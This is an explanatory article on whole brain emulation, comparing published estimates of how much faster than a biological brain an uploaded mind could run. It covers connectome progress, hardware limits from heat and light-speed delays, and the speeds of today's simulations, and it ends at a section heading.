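# Running an uploaded mind faster than a brain: what the speed gap between transistors and synapses would change

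## What is a brain emulation, and what does it mean to run one faster?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain, so that it behaves as that brain does and for the same reasons. Nobody has built one of a human brain. The idea, often called mind uploading, goes back at least to the computer scientist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, and Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it in 2008. It is of interest partly because transistors switch far faster than the junctions between brain cells pass on a signal, so a working emulation might do a year's worth of thinking in a day, or an hour. An emulation would also be a computer file, so its owner could copy it.

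The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that do its signalling. A neuron adds up the electrical input from other neurons. When the total crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down its output fibre. At the end of the fibre the pulse reaches a synapse, a narrow gap across which chemical messengers excite or inhibit the next cell. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) points out that one could compute this process mechanically given each cell's electrical properties and branching shape, the strength and delay of each synapse, and the concentrations of dozens of kinds of ion channel. A connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, supplies only some of these quantities.

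### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Sandberg and Bostrom in calling a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the brain, by whatever means, when given the same inputs and starting state. An emulation gives the same outputs because it carries out the same internal chain of causes as the brain, down to some chosen level of physical detail.

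Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would most likely make up something plausible, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation of the diarist would recall the memory, or report that there was none.

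Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of emulation. A group led by Bingni Brunton at the University of Washington demonstrated this in March 2026, as the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука reports in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026). The group turned a roundworm's connectome into an artificial network and fed it the sensory signals of a simulated fly's body. They trained a small network on the gait of real flies and placed it between the worm network's outputs and the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked with convincing joint movements and coordination, but the model was biologically meaningless, since a fly uses more neurons to drive its legs than the worm has in its whole body. Brunton's group called it a digital sphinx and concluded that a model is not an emulation unless its parts keep their biological meaning.

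In practice, whether a model counts as an emulation is a matter of degree. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on, among other things, the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, how far connections change with experience, and how fine the time steps are. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons. They treat faithfulness separately, because a model can have every required part and still predict the real brain badly.

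### The speed-up factor

A computer runs a brain model in small steps. From the present state of every neuron it works out the state a moment later, and then repeats. How long the machine takes over each step makes no difference to the result, so the same model can run slowly on a poor machine and quickly on a good one. The speed-up factor, k, is the number of seconds of brain activity that the machine computes in one second on an outside clock. Time as the emulated brain's own activity counts it is subjective time, time on the ordinary clock is outside time, and the relation between them is

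subjective time = k × outside time.

A living brain has k = 1, and a value below 1 means the model runs slower than that. The largest models have been in this slower range. For example, a Chinese simulation with 86 billion simplified neurons ran at 1/120 of natural speed.

| Speed-up factor k | One outside hour holds | One outside day holds | A subjective year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 year |
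| 1,000 | about 42 days | about 2.7 years | about 8.8 hours |
| 10,000 | about 1.1 years | about 27 years | about 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | about 114 years | about 2,700 years | about 32 seconds |

Running the model faster changes its speed relative to an outside clock, but not the relative timing of events inside it. At k = 1,000,000, a signal that takes five milliseconds to get from one neuron to the next still takes five milliseconds of subjective time, and a train of thought still takes as many spikes. Subjective time here is a count of brain activity and doesn't tell us how long the time would feel.

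### One person, scanned and copied

In the thought experiment used from here on, technicians scan one adult, with her particular skills and gaps, and build an emulation from the scan. They change nothing about her except k. They can also copy her at any moment, and each copy starts out identical to the emulation it came from, then diverges as its experiences differ. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue among researchers, discusses a practical version of the idea, in which people who work on AI safety are scanned and run faster, whereas the usual plan is to make them more productive.

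What a fast upload could get done hardly depends on how the brain was scanned, and it does not depend on whether the upload is the same person as the original. The philosopher Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three routes. In the destructive one, technicians freeze the brain and record it layer by layer. In the gradual one, tiny devices replace neurons one at a time. The nondestructive one leaves the original person alive alongside the upload, and Chalmers calls the two BioDave and DigiDave. He has no settled view on whether DigiDave is the same person as the Dave who was scanned. He leans towards saying that a person could survive a destructive upload, but he would hesitate to try it.

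Brain emulation depends on two assumptions. The first is that a scan can capture, and a model can use, whatever detail in the brain matters to thinking. The second is that a model with that detail would think as the brain does. Both assumptions have serious critics.

### Can a scan capture what matters?

In the dialogue, the researcher known as davidad argues that a modeller can leave out most of the brain's machinery, including the cell's gene regulation. People react within a fraction of a second, so single neurons must respond faster still, which is too fast for chemicals to diffuse any further than across a synapse. Everything else that matters to quick thinking must then be electrical, and in brain tissue voltage differences exist only across membranes. So the information processing happens in membranes and synapses.

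After giving this argument, davidad warns against the common next step of assuming that the shapes of the cells and the wiring between them are enough to emulate a brain. Membranes carry many kinds of protein, and he bets that at least dozens of these differ in ways that change how a neuron handles its signals. He also thinks the brain stores much of its memory in the relative densities of receptors at its synapses, which a picture of the wiring may not show. He gives these proteins about a 70% chance of being a serious obstacle, and glia, the non-neuronal cells that surround and support neurons, about 30%.

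These are one person's guesses, but the uncertainty behind them is widely shared. For Zanichelli and colleagues, a central unresolved question is which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Their candidates include glia, hormones and gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Eve Marder's work on a small cluster of lobster neurons gives good reason for worry. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, she showed that a circuit behaves quite differently when its chemical surroundings change, even if its wiring stays the same.

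Another limit of the argument from reaction times is that it shows at most what a brain needs to get through the next second or so. The woman in the thought experiment also has to learn, forget, sleep and recover, and the brain does much of that through slow chemistry. A model without the slow parts might converse very well and still break down within a subjective month, which at k = 1,000 lasts 45 minutes.

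Zanichelli and colleagues propose settling the question with experiments on small animals. Researchers would collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worm, fish or fly, and see which details a model can do without. The assumption will remain unconfirmed until someone has carried out this research.

### Would the model think?

A more radical objection is that even a complete scan would not be enough, because thinking is something living bodies do and no computation could amount to it. Flux's *The myth of mind uploading*, an essay based on a February 2026 talk at the Medical University of Vienna, makes this case and puts the chance of mind uploading ever happening at basically zero. It rejects computational functionalism, the view that a mind is a pattern of rule-governed steps that different materials could carry out. The essay argues that this view confuses a description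 of the mind with the mind itself, since researchers abstract the pattern from continuous, intertwined electrical, chemical and mechanical processes in living tissue, and nobody can separate it from that tissue and transfer it elsewhere.

Chalmers gives the best-known functionalist reply. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, and she goes on saying that she is conscious. Chalmers concludes that her experience stays too, because he finds both alternatives hard to believe. If it vanished all at once, a single neuron, or some part of one, would make the whole difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded, she would be badly wrong about her own experience while reasoning as well as ever. On his view, consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one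 another, whatever they are made of. He grants that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but he thinks a simulated mind is a mind, just as a simulated computer is a computer.

The Flux essay replies that the replacement story treats a brain like the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians swapped one at a time. Planks have definite edges and can be removed cleanly, so a new one can do exactly what the old one did. If neurons are too entangled with the rest of the body for that, the replacement can't begin. The essay identifies a real gap, since Chalmers openly assumes that exact functional stand-ins are possible and says his argument fails if some part of a neuron's behaviour can't be computed. But the messiness and continuity of neurons don't show that a computer couldn't model them closely enough, and we can find out only by trying.

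"Think" here can mean having conscious experiences or solving problems and making decisions. A critic who holds that only living tissue can be conscious may still accept that an emulation would solve the same problems and make the same decisions as the person. The claims about what a fast mind could achieve would then still hold, and only the questions about what its life would be like would no longer apply. A critic who denies that the emulation would behave like the person is rejecting the whole thought experiment.

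### From worm to mouse

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped its full wiring about ten times. Closed-loop models, in which a simulated worm senses and moves in a simulated world, now reproduce some of the real worm's basic behaviour.

Most of the recent progress has been in flies. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of a whole female fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The same year Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley turned a map of this kind into a crude running model, with identical settings for every neuron and connection strengths based on the number of synapses. Of the 164 predictions they could check by experiment, 91% were correct, though all of them concerned feeding or antennal grooming.

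In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, connected Shiu's model to a simulated fly body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The simulated fly walked, groomed itself and ate. But the company's engineers had to design, and partly train, the step that turns the firing of neurons into forces at the joints. The digital sphinx had exposed the same weak point. By mid-October no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system had appeared. New maps then joined the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, so that a modeller can follow a signal from the senses to the neurons that move the legs. The map of a female fly came out in June, and that of a male, with 166,700 neurons, on 3 September. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the human labour behind the male map at 44 years. Hobbyists soon had fly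 brains playing video games. Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies", after finding that the connectome contributed little to most of these demonstrations.

The most informative test so far came in October. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of 172,433 neurons from the female map, kept Shiu's settings, and let it steer a simulated body through two fixed rules with no training. It reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas full of obstacles. When they shuffled which neurons connected to which, while keeping each neuron's number of connections, the figure fell to 18%, which shows that the performance depended on the measured wiring. A good map therefore gives a modeller much of what they need, but the model's failures show that some biology is still missing. The simulated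 fly's escape signal died before it reached the jump muscle, because in the animal an electrical junction helps to carry it and the map leaves such junctions out. An odour also set off 68% of the cells in the simulated fly's memory centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, until the researchers weakened one class of synapse by hand.

Emulating a mouse brain is much further off. The largest piece of mouse brain anyone has reconstructed in dense detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, but nobody has traced the wiring of a whole mouse cortex for such a model to copy. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that human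 proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, by one of the people behind the 2025 report, argues that better microscopy, coloured protein tags and automated tracing have cut this to about five years and $100 million. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, though nothing published about its fly makes that look likely.

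The equivalent sample for human brains is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers have fully checked 104 of the neurons in it. A modeller needs recordings of the living brain at work as well as its wiring, and no one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, not even in the worm. A review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, concludes that measurement, more than computing power, is the main barrier to copying one person's brain. In November 2026 a Stanford initiative announced plans for a "digital twin" of the human brain, to be trained on five years of data that its scientists have yet to collect. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about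 whether the twin is feasible or would be of much use.

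## How much faster are transistors than synapses, and how much of that gap could an emulation keep?

If someone overcomes these obstacles and builds a faithful emulation of the woman in the thought experiment, how fast she can think will depend on the hardware. The parts of a computer chip work millions of times faster than the parts of a brain, which is the basis for the familiar claim that an uploaded mind would think a million times faster than a person. But a chip needs many steps to do what a neuron does in one, so an emulation would lose some of this advantage, and on the wrong hardware it would lose nearly all of it.

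### The raw comparison

A passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, compares a neuron's peak firing rate of about 200 spikes a second with a processor clock rate of about two billion ticks a second. In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson says that spikes travel along nerve fibres at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light. In good cable, signals travel at closer to two thirds of the speed of light, or 200 million metres per second. The gap in response times is the widest of the three. A synapse takes about a thousandth of a second to respond, while the fastest circuits Hanson cites switch in one and a half trillionths of a second.

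| Quantity | Brain | Electronics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition rate | 200 spikes a second | 2 billion clock cycles a second | 10 million |
| Signal speed | about 100 m/s in a fast fibre | about 200 million m/s in a cable | 2 million |
| Response time | about 1 millisecond at a synapse | 1.5 trillionths of a second | about 700 million |

People have made this comparison since the first electronic computers. In *The general and logical theory of automata*, a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann estimated that a neuron needs at least 1/200 of a second to fire and recover, while a vacuum tube in a computer could switch about a million times a second. That gives a ratio of 5,000, which he cut to about 2,000 because tubes in real machines spent part of their time idle. He treated the neuron as an on-off switch, but acknowledged that this was a simplification and that much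 of what happens in the body, and even inside the neuron, doesn't work that way.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated that machine components were about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he did not expect a thinking machine to be a thousand times faster than a person. He called the difference a "margin of safety" that could cover losses of speed from many causes, which is still the right way to view it.

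In *Engines Of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about molecular machines, estimated that a brain-like device could run a million times faster than a brain. He cited experimental switches that responded a hundred million times faster than synapses, and electronic signals that travelled a million times faster than nerve signals. He used the smaller number because the device can't run faster than signals can cross it. He thought that shrinking it to under a cubic centimetre would shorten the signal paths and raise the speedup past ten million. He called the estimate crude, partly because a synapse is more complicated than a switch and changes its structure as the brain learns.

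Later versions often dropped these qualifications. Bostrom (2009) wrote in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, that an artificial neuron "can operate a million times faster than its biological counterpart". That may well be achievable for a single neuron. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the book, lists components ten million times faster than neurons and communication about two million times faster. None of these figures measures how fast a whole mind would run.

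### From clock speed to thinking speed

A chip does very little in one clock cycle, perhaps adding two numbers. Updating a simulated neuron takes many such steps, because the chip has to compute everything from the arrival of inputs to the sending of a spike.

Let c be the number of cycles this takes and f the number of cycles per second. One update then lasts c/f seconds on the outside clock. In that time the emulation moves forward by some small amount of brain time, t. Dividing t by the outside time gives the speed-up factor:

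k = t ÷ (c / f) = f × t / c.

The count c must include everything that has to finish before the next update can start, such as waiting for data and the processor's work on other neurons.

With a clock of 1 GHz (a billion cycles a second), updates that each cover one millisecond, and one cycle per update, the speedup k is 1,000,000,000 × 0.001 / 1, or a million. This is the popular claim, and it requires a circuit that can compute a neuron's entire update in one cycle.

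A more detailed model gives a much lower figure. A spike lasts only about a millisecond, so a model that follows its shape has to take shorter steps, say 0.1 milliseconds. If each step takes 1,000 cycles, k falls to 100, even though every neuron still has its own processor. At that speed, about three months of subjective time pass in one outside day.

In the third case the neurons share processors. If 86 billion neurons are spread over a million processors, each processor simulates 86,000 of them. At only 10 cycles per neuron, a full round takes 860,000 cycles. With 1 GHz clocks and one-millisecond updates, k is about 1.2, so a million processors would run the emulation only slightly faster than a living brain.

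That figure leaves out the synapses. A human brain has around 100 trillion, or 100 million per processor. If each synapse took one cycle in every round, k would drop to about 0.01. A program can avoid most of this work at low firing rates by processing a synapse only when a spike arrives there, but the processors still have to find the right synapses in memory.

The formula also shows why the ten-million ratio between clock rate and firing rate is not a speed-up factor. A 2 GHz clock gives k = 10 million only if t is five milliseconds, the shortest gap between spikes, and c is 1. The chip would then have to do in one clock tick everything that a neuron and its thousands of synapses do between one spike and the next.

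### What ordinary processors lose

The LessWrong post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why a chip's clock speed overstates how fast it can run an AI language model. The same point applies to any large network of simple units. The post's example is Nvidia's A100, whose clock runs at up to 1.41 GHz. Fetching a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 cycles, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Even a tiny matrix multiplication, the basic operation in language models, takes at least about 4.5 microseconds, including the overhead of starting the job. A multiplication large enough to keep the chip's circuits busy takes about 100 microseconds.

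A large language model does around 200 of these multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and each can start only after the previous one finishes. That takes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. The clock ticks about 28 million times for every token.

The chip can serve many users during those 20 milliseconds, so its total output is large, but no answer comes sooner. An emulation would have the same limit, because the brain's next state depends on its present one. Spare capacity could run more copies of the woman but could not make any of them think faster.

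In the discussion under the post, a reader objects that once a computer can do a task at all, it does it far faster than people do. The reply is that how much faster varies widely by task. A model that writes 50 tokens a second is perhaps 20 times as fast as a quick typist, whereas a computer multiplies large numbers ten billion or more times as fast as a person. Both tasks run on similar chips at similar clock speeds, and nearly all the difference comes from how many steps each task takes.

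The post is persuasive about chips of this kind, which are built to do as much arithmetic as possible, but less so about hardware in general. Another reader points out that a chip with its memory spread among its processors could drastically cut the delay at each step, even if it did not do vastly more arithmetic in total. How much memory slows real brain simulations has to be measured, but an emulation need not run on a shared processor with separate memory.

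### A circuit for every synapse

Each synapse in the brain is a separate physical structure that stores its own strength and does its own small computation, and all of them can act at once. Around 2011 Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-like computing, argued that engineers should copy this arrangement. In an ordinary computer, a digital multiplier may use hundreds of thousands of transistors to do the work of one synapse, with far more precision than the job requires, and it then has to wait for numbers to arrive from memory.

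Cannell proposed using memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. A memristor could store a synapse's strength and apply it to a signal in one operation, and the currents from many memristors would add up on a shared wire without further computing. He estimated that 100 trillion of them, one per synapse, might cost around $200,000 at the memory prices he expected. Such a brain would run at the speed of its circuits, billions of steps a second compared with about a thousand in a biological brain, so the speedup k would be about a million.

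He expected wiring to be a problem. He estimated that about 100 gigabits of spikes pass between regions of the brain every second. At k = 1,000,000 that becomes 100 million gigabits a second, which he hoped optical links on chips could carry. His timetable also depended on HP selling dense memristor chips by 2013, and HP missed that date. Another problem is that the brain learns partly by losing synapses and growing new ones elsewhere, while an array of memristors with fixed wiring can only change the strength of existing connections. Drexler's answer was to surround every switch with tiny machines that rebuild it, but nobody can make such machines.

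A reader of the LessWrong post who works on AI chips proposes a more conventional version, in which every connection in the network has its own multiplier. By this reader's count, Nvidia's H100 chip has about 560,000 multipliers, so a network with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon. It would run one to two million times faster than a brain whose neurons update once or twice per millisecond, assuming each update takes one clock cycle. The reader later allows ten cycles per update, to cover the other steps and the signals between chips. A million-fold speed-up then requires a 10 GHz clock, while the H100's actual 1.755 GHz gives a speed-up of about 175,000. A network with 100 trillion connections would need the silicon of roughly 180 million H100s.

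Hanson notes that neurons usually seem to take at least 20 milliseconds to react, and that the fastest circuits could switch more than ten billion times in that period. If a program could compute one neuron's firing in 10,000 of those switching times, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. He thinks this is feasible because quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles. He assumes enough hardware to run all the neurons at once and to split the work for each neuron among several circuits.

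Hanson allows plenty of cycles per reaction (c), but his clock speed (f) is very optimistic. He uses about 670 GHz, the switching speed of single experimental circuits. Processor clocks run at a few gigahertz because each cycle must leave time for a signal to pass through a chain of transistors and the wires between them. At 1 GHz, 10,000 cycles per reaction would give a speed-up of 2,000. This also assumes that 10,000 cycles are enough to simulate a 20-millisecond reaction. If a faithful model has to move in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each reaction takes 200 steps, which leaves 50 cycles per step.

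*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a newer estimate that allows for slower circuits. It supposes that a chip needs 1,000 transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one spike. At a billion operations a second, the chip would still be 10,000 times faster than a neuron that spikes a hundred times a second. The 1,000 operations cover only the effects of the spike as it travels, not the work of deciding whether the neuron fires. The website says nobody knows how much circuitry that decision takes, but that it would be surprising if the shortest possible chain of steps were much longer than a thousand. It also describes a simpler machine with all its rules wired in, but says such a machine couldn't learn.

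Put into the formula, these estimates differ less in their view of the brain than in their hardware:

| Estimate | Hardware | f | t | c | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate ÷ firing rate | a circuit per neuron and synapse | 2 GHz | 5 ms | 1 | 10 million |
| Hanson | several very fast circuits per neuron | 670 GHz | 20 ms | 10,000 | 1.3 million |
| Cannell | a memristor per synapse | 1 GHz | 1 ms | 1 | 1 million |
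| LessWrong reader, ten cycles | a multiplier per synapse | 1.755 GHz | 1 ms | 10 | 175,000 |
| If Anyone Builds It | dedicated circuits for each spike | 1 GHz | 10 ms | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Detailed neuron model | a processor per neuron | 1 GHz | 0.1 ms | 1,000 | 100 |
| Shared processors | 86,000 neurons per processor | 1 GHz | 1 ms | 860,000 | 1.2 |

The best argument for the upper rows is that the brain works in few sequential steps, each made up of many operations running in parallel. Bostrom points out in the passage that AI Impacts reprints that whatever a brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred operations in sequence, because neurons are too slow. An engineer with unlimited silicon could therefore build a bigger machine that simulates each synapse in far more biological detail without slowing the emulation much, provided the extra calculations don't have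 to wait for one another.

Even so, c can't shrink to 1 in a digital machine. Adding up a thousand inputs takes at least ten rounds if circuits add them in pairs, since each round halves the count. The machine must then update the neuron's voltage, check whether the neuron fires and send the signal to the next one. With a gigahertz clock and a dedicated circuit for every neuron, 10 to 1,000 cycles per update looks reasonable, which puts k between about 100 and 100,000, depending on how fine the time steps must be. A k of a million would take analog parts like Cannell's or much faster clocks.

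### Heat

Every operation in a computer uses energy, which ends up as heat. If an operation uses the same energy at any speed, an emulation that runs k times faster needs k times the power. A brain uses about 20 watts, so a machine that matched the brain's efficiency and ran a million times faster would use about 20 megawatts.

Drexler described such a machine in 1986, using slightly lower figures. He imagined a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of circuits and channels for high-pressure cooling water. It would draw 15 megawatts and heat three tons of water a minute to boiling point. Every ten seconds it would do as much design work as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days. His figures are consistent with each other, but the block would give off several hundred times as much heat per litre as the core of a power reactor, so the design depends on far better cooling than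 anyone has built for a computer.

Present chips are also much less efficient than brains. The *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* post uses an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. An H100 does about as many but draws 700 watts, 35 times the brain's power. Running one mind at k = 1,000,000 would then take 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. Estimates of the brain's computing rate vary enormously, so the true figure could be far higher or lower.

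The assumption that power rises in proportion to speed fails near the top of a chip's range. To make transistors switch faster, engineers usually have to raise the voltage, and the energy per switch rises with the square of the voltage. Heat is the main reason processor clocks have stayed at a few gigahertz since the mid-2000s. Hanson accounts for this with his "top cheap" speed, the highest speed at which the cost of running an emulation is still roughly proportional to its speed. The website for *The Age of Em* says this proportionality probably holds for a factor of a million or more above and below human speed, though *Scales* adds that expensive energy or cooling could lower the upper limit. Hanson's speed-up of a million or more therefore depends on cheap power and good cooling.

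### The size of a fast mind

No signal can travel faster than light, which limits how large the hardware for a fast mind can be. Suppose a spike takes 10 milliseconds to travel between two distant brain regions. At k = 1,000,000, the emulation has to deliver the same signal in 10 nanoseconds, so the hardware for the two regions must be less than 3 metres apart, the distance light travels in that time. The limit is about 2 metres if the signal goes by cable, and any time spent on computing reduces it further. For neighbouring neurons with a delay of one millisecond, the hardware would have to be within 30 centimetres.

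If the parts are further apart than that, the signals arrive late, and the machine must either slow down to wait for them or change the timing inside the brain it is supposed to reproduce.

Bostrom uses the same arithmetic to show how large a mind could be. If a signal must cross the mind and return within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain can be at most about 60 centimetres across, whereas an electronic system could be about 1,500 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet. But a system that large would run at ordinary speed. To run at k = 1,000,000, it would have to shrink to 1.5 metres. Faster signals therefore allow a mind to be larger or faster, but the larger it is, the less it can be sped up.

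The main objection to the plan for a multiplier at every synapse is the time signals would take to cross the hardware. A critic in the LessWrong discussion calculates that 10¹⁵ multipliers at the H100's density would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes over 3 microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a single clock for the whole area could tick no faster than about 300,000 times a second. The reader who proposed the plan replies that engineers would instead use thousands of separate chips, each with its own fast clock, and connect them with optical fibre. Signals would still take time to travel between the chips. If two regions a kilometre apart must exchange spikes within 10 milliseconds of brain time, they can't run faster than k = 3,000, however fast the chips are. To do better, engineers would have to stack the circuits in three dimensions or make them much smaller.

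Packing the circuits closer together makes the heat harder to remove. When k rises tenfold, the greatest allowable width falls to a tenth and the volume to a thousandth, while power rises tenfold, so the heat per litre rises ten thousand times. At k = 1,000,000, 20 megawatts in a cube 3 metres wide is about 740 watts per litre, which liquid cooling could handle. At k = 10,000,000, it would be 200 megawatts in a 30-centimetre cube, or about 7 million watts per litre. Cannell also considered k = 1,000,000,000, at which light travels only 3 millimetres in the time allowed for a 10-millisecond brain delay. Unless hardware becomes far more efficient than the brain, a human-sized mind is unlikely to run much more than a million times faster than a brain.

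### Distance between minds

The same limit applies to two fast minds talking to each other over longer distances. Suppose they can tolerate a subjective round-trip delay of 0.1 seconds. At k = 1,000, that is 100 microseconds of outside time, in which light can travel 30 kilometres, so the two machines can be up to 15 kilometres apart. At k = 1,000,000, they have to be within 15 metres of each other, which means in the same building and probably the same room.

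| k | Longest path for a 10 ms brain delay | Greatest distance between two minds with a 0.1 s subjective round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 km | 15 km |
| 10,000 | 300 m | 1.5 km |
| 1,000,000 | 3 m | 15 m |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 mm | 15 mm |

These distances are for light in a vacuum. Ordinary cables and optical fibre cut them by about a third, and network equipment adds further delays.

Minds further apart could still write to each other. A message to the far side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds at the speed of light. The sender would wait a little over two subjective minutes for a reply at k = 1,000, and about a day and a half at k = 1,000,000. Either mind could avoid the wait by running more slowly during the exchange, but it would lose its speed advantage over the outside world for that time.

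The amount of data a mind can receive per subjective second also falls as k rises. At k = 1,000,000, a connection that carries a billion bits a second delivers only a thousand bits per subjective second, about the rate of a home modem in the early 1980s. Adding cables would make up for the lost data rate but would not reduce the delay.

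## How fast do simulations of brains run today?

The earlier figures are for machines that nobody has built, but researchers have timed many brain models on real hardware. Their speeds range from about a hundredth of biological speed, for a model with as many neurons as a human brain, to 10,000 times biological speed, for a small network of analog circuits.

### The largest models

The simulation with as many neurons as a human brain comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) ran 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about seven times a second on average, 79 seconds at 15 spikes a second, and 119 seconds at 30. At those speeds,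 a subjective year would take between 65 and 119 years. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is the slowest of the three results. Asimov Press says the run covered about five minutes of brain time, which would take ten hours at 1/120 speed.

The model is very simple for its size. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, a single voltage that rises with input, drains over time, and resets after the unit fires. The wiring comes from brain scans of one of the researchers. The team divided the scan into about 24,000 small blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They set the odds that neurons in two blocks connect using a second type of scan, which traces bundles of nerve fibres but doesn't show which way the signals travel. Neurons in the cortex got 1,000 synapses each on average, while real ones can have 10,000. Those in the cerebellum, which make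 up 69 billion of the total, got 100. The model has no signal delays and does not learn.

Lu and colleagues tuned the model until its simulated scanner signal matched the real one from the same man at rest, with an average correlation of 0.93. But the scanner records only one signal per block, and even in the cortex a block holds about 800,000 neurons. The match is therefore no evidence that any particular neuron in the model behaves like its counterpart in his brain, and the model is a simulation rather than an emulation.

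The model of the mouse cortex mentioned earlier is far smaller but more detailed. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues ran it in 2025 on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 brain regions, according to their university, UEC (2025). The researchers divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments, so the model follows how signals spread through a cell's branches. GeekWire reports that Fugaku, using more than 158,000 computing nodes, took at most 32 seconds to simulate each second. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the model, told GeekWire that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. He also cautioned that a model that runs is not necessarily complete or accurate. This model can't learn, and it leaves out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits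 respond.

### Why large models are slow

Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, divide the work of a typical simulation into a cycle of four phases:

1. Each processor moves its own neurons forward by a small step, often 0.1 milliseconds, and notes which of them fire.
2. It packs the spikes into a list.
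3. The processors exchange their lists.
4. Each processor looks up the synapses of every neuron that fired and adds each synapse's weight, its stored strength, to the input of the neuron on the other side.

In the last phase, the processor does only one addition per synapse, but first it has to fetch the synapse's weight, delay and target neuron from memory. A cortical neuron has thousands of targets, and their data are scattered across the machine, so the processor can't read them in one efficient sweep and spends most of its time waiting for memory. Exchanging spikes adds a second wait, because no processor can safely move on until it has received the spikes sent to it, so the slowest processor delays all the others.

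At a firing rate of seven spikes a second, each GPU in the Fudan simulation delivered about 370 million spikes to synapses per second of outside time. A GPU of that class, however, can do trillions of arithmetic operations a second. Lu and colleagues say that most of the time went on accessing memory and sending spikes between GPUs. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another paper on the Fudan platform, also identifies memory and communication, rather than computation, as the bottleneck. The team cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to half by placing neurons that often signal to each other on the same GPU, but the simulation still ran far slower than real time.

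*Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time* describes an IBM machine that simulates a small patch of cortex. When researchers replaced its simple neurons with ones that follow more complicated equations, the speed fell by no more than a few percent. This is further evidence that arithmetic was not the limit, because the speed should otherwise have fallen much more.

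Better chips will help less than their peak arithmetic speeds suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, that is growth of about 240-fold for arithmetic, 10-fold for memory and 5-fold for links.

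One remedy is event-driven computing, which skips synapses that receive no spike. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this can cut computation by a couple of orders of magnitude. It suits neuromorphic chips, which arrange memory and processing more like a brain does. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Intel's Hala Point, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or a little over 1% of the human brain's neurons and about 0.1% of its synapses. Event-driven computing saves less when many neurons fire at once, and it is hard to use with detailed neuron models whose voltages change continuously.

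### A patch of cortex at 22.7 times life speed

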